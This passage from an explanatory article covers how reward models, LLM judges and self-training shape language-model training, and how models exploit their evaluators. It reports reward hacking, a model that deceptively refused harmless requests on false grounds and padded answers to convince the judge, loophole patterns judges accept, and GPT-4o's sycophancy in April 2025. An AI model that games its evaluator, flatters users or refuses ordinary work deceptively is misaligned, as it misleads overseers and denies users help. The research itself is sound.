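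Such disagreement probably also limits how well any model can predict human choices. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on PPE-Preference, a collection of human choices between answers. Even GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the answer people preferred only 63–69% of the time. The same models scored above 91% on pairs from RewardBench 2, where one answer is supposed to be objectively better.

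Annotators can also agree and be wrong. Suppose annotators who can't see the lamp shop's terms compare two answers about its refunds, "30 days" and "I don't know this shop's policy, so please check its terms". If eight out of ten find the definite answer more helpful, the reward model learns to score it ln 4 = 1.39 higher, whatever the policy is. More annotators would make that estimate more precise but no more accurate about refunds, because the loss is the same whether they chose an answer for being correct or for looking correct. Annotators who don't know SQL could likewise prefer `DELETE FROM accounts;` because it is short and tidy, and the reward model would learn to favor it.

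Benchmarks can have the same problem. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each answer and kept the answer only if the models agreed, with spot checks by people. If both models made the same mistake, a reward model that judged the answer correctly would lose points.

### A reward without a separate model

A developer can also skip the reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the answering model trains on the comparisons directly. The score of an answer y to a question x is

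r(x, y) = β · ln(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to the whole answer, p₀ is the probability that a copy saved before this training gives to it, and β is a constant. These scores go into the same loss as before. When training starts, p equals p₀, so every score is zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the scores become 0.07 and −0.07 and the loss falls to 0.63.

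The reward in DPO exists only as a change in the model's own probabilities. This avoids training and running a separate reward model, but it adds no new information about answer quality.

Using DPO instead of training with a separate reward model seems to sacrifice little performance. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, DPO raised a model's average score on nine tests from 54.1 to 60.3, and the best model they trained with a separate reward model did only slightly better.

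### Scoring each step

Reward models usually give one score to a complete answer, which can hide faulty reasoning. Suppose a model has to take 15% off the price of an £80 lamp and writes "15% of 80 is 14, and 80 − 14 = 68". The final price is right, but only because two errors cancel out. A process reward model scores each step separately, so it can penalize both errors. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends this type when the quality of the steps is critical, because scoring only the outcome doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

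The drawback is that someone has to label the steps. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, avoids human labels by having a model continue from each step several times. A step scores well if many of the continuations reach the known final answer. After "15% of 80 is 14", most continuations would give £66, so the step would score badly. Training still requires a reference answer for every question, but the finished reward model can score steps on questions without one.

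### Writing a critique before the score

A generative reward model writes a critique and then gives a score or choice, much like a prompted judge, but it is trained for the task. In the simplest form of this training, the model receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasons in its critique.

A generative reward model can prefer the better answer for the wrong reason, as an example from Lai and colleagues shows. A user writes that they froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and offers some advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. The reward model correctly preferred the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason was the bullet points. If it scores other answers the same way, a model trained on its judgments could learn to add bullet points instead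 of sympathy.

To measure how often reward models choose the correct answer for faulty reasons, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare the models' critiques with model explanations of the correct choice. The accuracy of two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. But when RRM-32B chose correctly on RewardBench 2, its reasons failed the comparison 37% of the time, against 20% for Qwen3-14B. On the other two benchmarks, the failure rates were around 60% for RRM-32B and under 41% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then trained the same 8B model with each reward model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

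Two reward models are too few to establish that the faulty reasons caused the collapse. Gemini compared the reasons with explanations it had written itself, so some mismatches may be valid reasons missing from its explanations. Still, training on verdicts alone seems risky. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.2 points, while the share of correct choices with bad reasons grew from 20% to 29%. When a correct choice earned a reward only if the reasons also matched, accuracy rose to 92% and that share fell to 15%.

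Writing a critique first doesn't always make a reward model more accurate. In the LitBench experiments, a generative model that named the better story without explaining its choice matched human readers about 78% of the time, while a version that explained its reasoning first matched them 72% of the time. Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise when a model predicts which story people will enjoy.

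### Writing the criteria for each question

Some reward models write a rubric for each question before they judge the answers. If a language model lists criteria without guidance, the list tends to be long and repetitive. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CDRRM* that most examples in an existing dataset had at least seven criteria, and that deleting some criteria changed accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

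One method builds rubrics from the differences between a preferred answer and a rejected one. A large model compares the two, quoting the passages that support its points, and turns the differences into a few criteria. The researchers keep a rubric only if a judge that follows it picks the answer people preferred. They used about 3,000 of the resulting examples to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write rubrics for new pairs.

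One test pair contained two executive summaries of a website. The first was a complete sentence, and the second was a long, formatted report that broke off mid-line. Without a rubric, the judge chose the report for its depth and didn't mention that it was cut off. With a rubric that required a complete summary and no unrequested headings, the judge chose the one-sentence summary.

Across three benchmarks, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 76.4% without a rubric and 85.8% with the new rubrics. With rubrics from a model that had learned without the analysis of differences, it averaged 79.0%. The gains were largest on hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. On these pairs, the 8B judge with a rubric scored 81%, while INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a large scalar reward model, scored 45%, which is worse than guessing. The same reward model scored 95% on the original RewardBench.

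These gains come partly from the rubric writer doing some of the judging. It reads both answers, so a rule against stopping in the middle of a sentence, for example, already points to the flaw in one of them. The rubric therefore gives the judge some of what the rubric writer learned from people's choices. The method is still useful because a developer can read the rule and reject it if it is wrong. Liu and colleagues haven't yet used their rubrics to train an answering model.

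### Answers that a program can check

For some questions, a program can provide the reward. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known correct one. In programming, it runs the code and checks the result. Developers call these verifiable rewards. They come from checking the answer itself, whereas a reward model predicts what annotators would have thought of it.

A developer could run the delete command on a test database with two accounts, one used yesterday and one unused for three years. `DELETE FROM accounts;` removes both, so a test that checks whether the active account still exists will fail, no matter how friendly the explanation is. But the command will pass if the only test is whether the unused account is gone. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that tests for code are always incomplete in this way. Checkers for mathematics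 usually ignore the steps and sometimes misread the final answer.

Someone also has to supply the correct answer or write the tests. Developers can do that for training questions, but a new question from a user usually has neither. A simple program also can't judge a story or find out a shop's refund period. Even in mathematics, a checker may fail if the answer is an equation or another expression that can be written in many ways.

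*RLLM*, an undated preprint from Meta by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, compares training Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 problems whose answers a rule-based program could check with training it on 3,000 whose answers the program couldn't check reliably. The table gives the model's average score on five mathematics competitions, which was 35.2% before training.

| Source of the reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
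|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker with the correct answers | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Scalar reward model (8B), no correct answers | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Generative reward model (32B), no correct answers | 41.2% | 43.4% |
| Generative reward model (32B) with the correct answers | 40.9% | 43.2% |

The rule-based checker worked on easy-to-check problems but was nearly useless on the others. The generative reward model did well on both, even without the correct answers. Its size explains part of its lead over the scalar model. When an ordinary Llama 8B model provided the rewards for the hard-to-check problems, the result was 35.7%, no better than with the scalar model.

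The generative reward model learned from solutions that the 1.7B model had written and a stronger model had marked as right or wrong. This training raised its accuracy on such solutions from 70% to 81%. A similarly trained version that was given the correct answers reached 92%. Despite the difference in accuracy, the models trained with the two versions were almost equally good.

### Using reference answers where no program can check

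An open-ended request has no single correct answer, but a good example answer can still help a judge. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* with a model that judges its own answers. They paid about $40 to have DeepSeek-V3 write reference answers to 60,000 requests. At the prices Lambert gives, the same number of human preference labels would cost about $60,000 or more.

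The researchers first trained two small models to imitate the reference answers. Each model then wrote five answers to every request and, with the reference answer in its prompt, compared all ten pairs. The best and worst of the five became a training pair for DPO. For comparison, the researchers repeated this without the reference answers, and again with ArmoRM, a trained scalar reward model, choosing the pairs. The scores come from two benchmarks on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

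| What chose the training pairs | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen 2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| The model itself, without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The reference answers improved every result, and with them self-judging roughly matched or beat the trained reward model. They helped most on coding and mathematics. They also helped when the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote them, though Llama's gain on AlpacaEval shrank to 1.8 points.

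The instructions to the judge mattered too. In a separate test of 11 judges against human choices, accuracy was 72.3% with a standard prompt and no reference answer. Adding a reference answer with little guidance raised accuracy to only 74.0%, while telling the judge to check facts and quality against the reference raised it to 79.1%. The training results are less certain because LLM judges produced all the scores. The models wrote answers that those judges scored higher, but people might see a smaller improvement.

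### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness in training?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark scores. One benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts on factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows some of the results in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), collected in June 2026.

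| Evaluator | Type | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | Judge with a library of rubrics and checking tools | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 84.1 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | Rubric-based | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted judge | 81.1 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | Generative reward model | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 64.9 |

The small scalar model scores about the same as Skill-RM, which uses a model more than three times as large and judges in several steps. Skill-RM's advantage comes from selecting the relevant material. When Chen and colleagues instead put all the material into the judge's prompt, the judge's average score on three benchmarks fell from 83.9 to 81.0, while Skill-RM scored 86.2. The scores of around 90% that Lai and colleagues report for RewardBench 2 aren't comparable with these, because their version has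 two answers per question.

Reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 also tend to be better at picking the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from a range of other tests. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of their picks was 0.87.

These scores are a much poorer guide for training. The same researchers trained a model with 17 different reward models. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models. Some of the highest-scoring ones hardly helped because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a top reward model to their own model instead of downloading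 the reward model itself.

Other studies also found a mismatch between reward models' benchmark scores and the results of training with them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that the two were negatively correlated for top models on the first RewardBench. Skywork's scalar model, the one in the table, led public reward models on RewardBench 2 at the time of the Meta experiments, but training with it improved results on the hard-to-check problems by only 0.8 points. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this mismatch the "proxy gap" and reports that its own tests, which use personal preferences, predict training results better.

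One reason for the gap is that training changes the answers. A benchmark uses a fixed set, but a model in training gradually starts writing answers unlike those the reward model learned from, including some that exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). Whitehouse and colleagues also trained reward models on answers from models other than the one they wanted to improve. Those reward models became more accurate on answers like their training data, but this did not lead to better results when they were used in training.

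Another reason, according to Shang and colleagues, is that a benchmark counts every wrong ranking equally while training does not. In a simplified version of their theory, training raises an answer's probability at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between the answer's reward and the average reward. Suppose a model gives a bad answer 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16, so the rate is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008 for the excellent one. Training therefore raises the mediocre answer's probability about 12 times as fast, and the model may get stuck on that answer for a long time.

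If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average reward falls to 0.01, the rate for the mediocre answer becomes slightly negative, and only the excellent answer gains. This error helps training, although a benchmark that compared the bad and mediocre answers would count it as a mistake. Partial credit for half-right answers can slow training for the same reason. Shang and colleagues designed versions of ranking accuracy that weigh errors by their likely harm. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

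## What happens when a model is trained to please its evaluator?

A model learns to write more of whatever its evaluator scores highly, including answers the evaluator overrates. A scoring error that hardly matters on a benchmark can therefore come to affect most of the model's answers during training.

Suppose a model writes an ordinary answer 99% of the time and a worthless one 1% of the time. The evaluator correctly gives the ordinary answers 0.5 but mistakenly gives the worthless ones 1, so it scores 99% of the model's answers correctly. Training usually aims to maximize the average reward r minus β·KL. The optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a worthless answer by exp(0.5/0.1) ≈ 148, from 1:99 to 148:99. Now 60% of the answers are worthless, and the same evaluator scores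 only 40% correctly. If β is 0.05, 99.6% of the answers are worthless.

Real training runs often stop well before this optimum, and a model can't learn a trick it never tries. We need experiments to find out how serious the problem is in practice.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 comparisons between answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models.

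They did this in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Either way, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the gold score R follows

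R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted to the experiments, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers than that lowers the score. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

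The fall in quality suggests that the search found kinds of answers that the reward model consistently overrates. Simple random noise in the reward model would not produce such a fall. If the noise varied as much as the true scores, about half of any gain in the measured score would still be real, so quality would keep rising.

A more capable model did not find these answers sooner in this experiment. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the start. Both policies are tiny by current standards, and the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization.

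### Training against a judge that reasons

Gao's reward models gave a score without writing anything. A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a design similar to Gao's. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores.

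Some of these smaller judges were trained to output only the score. Others were trained to reason first, by imitating the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and then being rewarded for scores close to that judge's. A third group was trained with the same reward but without the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained three small chat models against the judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold-standard judge score the results. For some of the judges, the table shows agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, times 100) and what happened in training.

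| Judge used in training | Agreement on the fixed test set | Gold-standard score of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Failed to reach a high level |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising to a high level |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising to a high level |

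Agreement on the fixed set did little to predict these outcomes. The second and third judges had nearly the same agreement but led to opposite results. The training score did not predict them either, since models earned close to the full 9 points from their own training judge in nearly every run.

Models trained with the imitation-trained reasoning judges improved slowly on the gold-standard judge's scores for 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their scores rose sharply. But when the researchers read 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, all of them used the same deception. The model refused harmless requests, such as a request for an essay, on false grounds and added text intended to convince the judge that refusing was correct. The gold-standard judge gave these answers high scores even though they were useless to the user.

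The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The deceptive Llama model scored 89.6%, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% but ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard technical requests, it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests, also by deception. The models trained from Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 scored much lower on Arena-Hard, so the starting model matters too.

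Judges that copied the gold-standard judge's reasoning probably copied its weaknesses too, so a model that learned to exploit such a copy also fooled the original. The other judges probably had different weaknesses, and the gold-standard judge could detect answers that exploited them. If so, a second judge is a useful check on training only when its weaknesses differ from the first judge's. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and an unrelated or newer judge might have detected the deception.

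### Which weakness will a model find?

Training can reinforce a model's use of a judge's weakness only if the model happens to try it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this fact to predict which weakness a model will exploit first. They studied 14 patterns of answer that contain no real work on the mathematics problem but that some judges accept. A pattern's exposure is how often the model produces it, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

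Each training step in the experiments used 256 responses. If 2% of responses follow a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the pattern earns about 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3 rewards per step. A second pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.5% of responses, earns about 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 rewards per step. The model should learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

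A pattern took hold in 12 of 36 training runs with seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs, and was the one the model produced most often in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took hold in these runs.

All seven judges were given the correct reference answer and only had to compare the response with it. The researchers measured six of them and found a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 on the model's own answers, which would be excellent on a benchmark. Yet on hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges (0.979) in all three runs and the less accurate one (0.933) in only one.

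Patterns took hold only on hard problems, and the training method helps to explain why. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, which has the model answer the same question several times (eight here) and compares each reward with the group's average. When the judge accepts a share q of the eight, an accepted response counts for

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

This is 1.87 if the judge accepts 20% of the responses, as it might on a hard problem, and 0.70 if it accepts 64%. A trick that earns the only reward in its group therefore changes the model much more than one that succeeds alongside many correct answers. Developers have good reason to train on problems that a model mostly gets wrong, but training also reinforces tricks most strongly on those problems.

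In these experiments, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model used one of the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses. To produce any exploitation, the researchers first taught it the patterns by including them in about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples. In six further runs, with only two patterns in 3–3.8% of the examples, exposure again predicted every time which pattern would come first. However, the method can't predict a trick that nobody has listed. The deception that Liu and colleagues found became widespread only after hundreds of steps, while these runs lasted 300.

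### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some developers use the model's own answers to evaluate it instead of an outside judge. In the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Responses that give this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. If seven of ten responses say that the lamp shop allows refunds for 30 days, training makes "30 days" more likely, whatever the shop's terms are.

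The method still brings large gains in mathematics. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the questions from several tests without showing them the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and Mistral Nemo, which could solve hardly any AIME problems before training, didn't improve on them.

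*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote can go wrong in two ways. The model's most common answer may be wrong, in which case more samples won't help. Or the sample may be too small to show which answer is most common. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a vote among three samples picks the less common answer 35% of the time, and a vote among 64 picks it about 5% of the time.

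On a single question, rewarding the majority makes the model more certain of what it already believed. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best response to the reward raises it to

p′ = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer the model initially gives 40% of the time rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three rounds of full optimization. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that the model ends up always giving its initial majority answer, as long as that answer stays in the majority. They also trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. Training changed whether the model answered correctly on only three of them.

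That alone can't explain the gains, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 was higher than the 66.4% its majority vote scored at the start. The model must have learned something from one problem that helped with others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how this can happen even when many votes are wrong. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of problems. A problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, so the direction of that change depends on the rest of the batch. Adjustments from wrong votes on different problems point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while those from correct votes point partly in the same direction.

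In one early batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the training step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Across five models, the average adjustment from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers, within the margin of error. Randomly reversing a share ε of the correct rewards shortens the average adjustment to 1 − 2ε of its length without changing its direction, so with 30% reversed, the model learns 40% as fast. When the same share was reversed according to response length, the adjustment no longer pointed the right way. A learned reward model also did measurably worse than the majority vote, because it gives higher rewards to certain kinds of response on every problem.

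### When self-training collapses

The cancellation doesn't last if training goes on long enough. Wilson and colleagues found that training on true answers still finished ahead. He and colleagues found that self-training eventually made models worse. He's group trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five rewards based on how much the model's own answers agreed or how confident it was. At first, majority voting did as well as training on the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the settings mostly just changed when this happened, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

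The rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the total probability of an answer, the model's answers became very short, because every extra word lowers the total. When the reward was low uncertainty about the next word, the model repeated itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. With majority voting, performance declined more slowly, but it can become just as bad. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated physics problem, and it received the full reward both times because all its samples agreed.

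Collapse depends on the number of training problems. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. It stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. It even improved on other tests after training on 32 problems, nearly all of which it had previously got wrong.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. A model learns some preferences that are specific to one problem and others, such as a preference for the answer 0, that affect every problem at once. With N problems, each specific preference gets only 1/N of the training signal, while a general preference gets signal from all of them. If N is small, the model settles on a separate answer to each problem before a general preference can build up. If N is large, the general preference has time to grow and eventually overrides the separate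 answers. This kind of collapse is a shared error, so the cancellation that Wilson and colleagues describe does not stop it.

In Ding's simulations, the tipping point comes at about

N = 2.6/(λ²G),

where λ is how strongly the general preference affects each problem and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Suppose the model begins by favoring one of two answers by 62% to 38% on every problem, which makes G about 0.51. With λ = 0.15 the tipping point is about 225 problems, and with λ = 0.3 it is about 56. Ding also tested the idea in a small neural network. Removing the part that moved all the answers together prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory was less successful at forecasting individual runs, where its predictions were right no more often than a rule of always predicting collapse.

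### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also be the evaluator that a model learns to please. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

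OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

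Giving user ratings more weight can make training favor flattery, even if every answer's individual scores stay the same. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.58. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58.

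OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Given the good results, OpenAI released the model despite the experts' unease.

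The user trial was a weak check on this problem. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings would probably do well on them, whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering.

The company can't say how much the new reward contributed, because it made several changes at once. It says the ratings probably amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. On the Sunday after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

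### What has helped

Researchers and developers have tried remedies for each kind of evaluator. Most of the remedies in the table delay the problem or make it less severe.

| Evaluator | Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | More parameters or more training comparisons | Higher peak quality and less overoptimization |
| Reward model | A KL penalty | About the same as stopping training earlier |
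| LLM judge that only gives scores | A larger judge | A higher peak and a later fall |
| LLM judge that only gives scores | A KL penalty, at four strengths | The gold-standard score still fell |
| LLM judge that only gives scores | A rubric from the gold-standard judge for each request | Agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the score still fell |
| LLM judge with a reference answer | A rule against the pattern that the model had exploited | Another pattern took hold 10 or 20 steps later than the first had |
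| The model's own majority vote | A bonus for varied answers across problems | Prevented one uniform answer, but did not preserve accuracy |
| Users' ratings | Tests for sycophancy, and a right to block a release over behavior | OpenAI reported no measurement |

Stopping training early takes little effort, but it requires knowing when quality has peaked, and the training score keeps rising past that point. Gao and colleagues could identify the peak because they also scored answers with a gold model. This would not have worked in the reasoning-judge experiments, where the gold-standard judge's score kept rising too, and the researchers discovered the deception by reading the answers.

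Warning the judge didn't help much. Liu and colleagues had already told the gold-standard judge to look out for answers written to win a high score. After they found the deception, they tried several new prompts aimed directly at it, but the judge still missed it. Training with judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning led to higher gold-standard scores than training with judges that wrote about 40, but it also produced the Llama model that learned to deceive.

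Using a judge with fewer weaknesses helps. Lyu and colleagues tested several judges, including a small model built specifically to compare answers with references. It accepted each pattern on no more than 0.4% of the problems, and no pattern became common in any of the six training runs that used it. Developers can measure these acceptance rates before training starts. Such a reliable judge would probably be much harder to build without reference answers.

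Most of OpenAI's changes were to how it decides whether to release a model. It promised to treat behavior such as sycophancy and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say that it will stop training on thumbs ratings.

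For self-training, the most promising remedies use evidence from outside the vote. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models checked their own solutions to a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, without collapsing. The less reliable base version succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using a tool to check the most popular answer before rewarding it, so that a common mistake doesn't gain votes with every round.

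Where no such check exists, a developer can pay for correct answers to some of the problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that this substantially reduced collapse when the problems were chosen by knowing where the vote was wrong, which a developer without an answer key would have to guess.

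## What do users' ratings and next actions reveal?

Users know what they wanted and whether the answer worked, while other evaluators mostly have to guess. Even a careful prompt leaves out much of what a user wants. A short question, for example, doesn't mean the user wants a short answer. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026), a method for adapting a model to individual users, is based on the premise that people often discover their preferences only when they see an answer and want to change it.

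A user who has just read an answer can tell whether it fits the request, but usually can't tell yet whether it will work. Most ratings come at this stage. Developers see only the user's reaction and have to work out the reason for it.

| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user was pleased | Why, and with which part of the conversation |
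| Vote between two answers | Which one the user liked better | Whether either was correct |
| Rephrased question | The answer missed something | Whether the answer or the question was at fault |
| Correction | What was wrong, and often how to fix it | Whether the user is right |
| Request for a new answer | The user wanted to see another version | Whether the first was bad or the user was curious |
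| Edit to the text | Which words the user changed | Whether the change fixes an error or suits a taste |
| Acceptance of suggested code | It looked good enough to keep | Whether it works |
| Silence | Very little | Whether the user was satisfied or gave up |

### Who leaves a rating

Most users never press the thumbs buttons, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose 9,000 of a model's 10,000 answers are good, and that 1% of users who get a good answer give it a thumbs up, while 5% of those who get a bad answer give it a thumbs down. The model then receives 90 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, so 64% of its ratings are positive although 90% of its answers were good. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not correct this bias.

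The bias is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds of a positive rating = odds of a good answer × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users)

Here the odds of a positive rating are 9 × 0.01/0.05 = 1.8, so 64% of ratings are positive. If a new model version raises the share of good answers to 95%, the odds become 19 × 0.2 = 3.8, and 79% of ratings are positive. The developer would correctly conclude that the model had improved, but would see a gain of 15 percentage points instead of 5. The comparison fails if how often satisfied or dissatisfied users leave ratings also changes. For example, if a more prominent thumbs-down button made dissatisfied users twice as likely to leave a rating, the original 64% would fall to 47% with no change in the answers.

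The example so far assumes that users recognize every bad answer. If they miss the errors in 400 of the 1,000 bad answers, 9,400 satisfied users leave 94 thumbs up and 600 dissatisfied users leave 30 thumbs down. The missed errors raise the share of positive ratings to 76%. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would reduce the bias caused by dissatisfied users rating more often, provided that most of the sample replied, but users would still miss errors.

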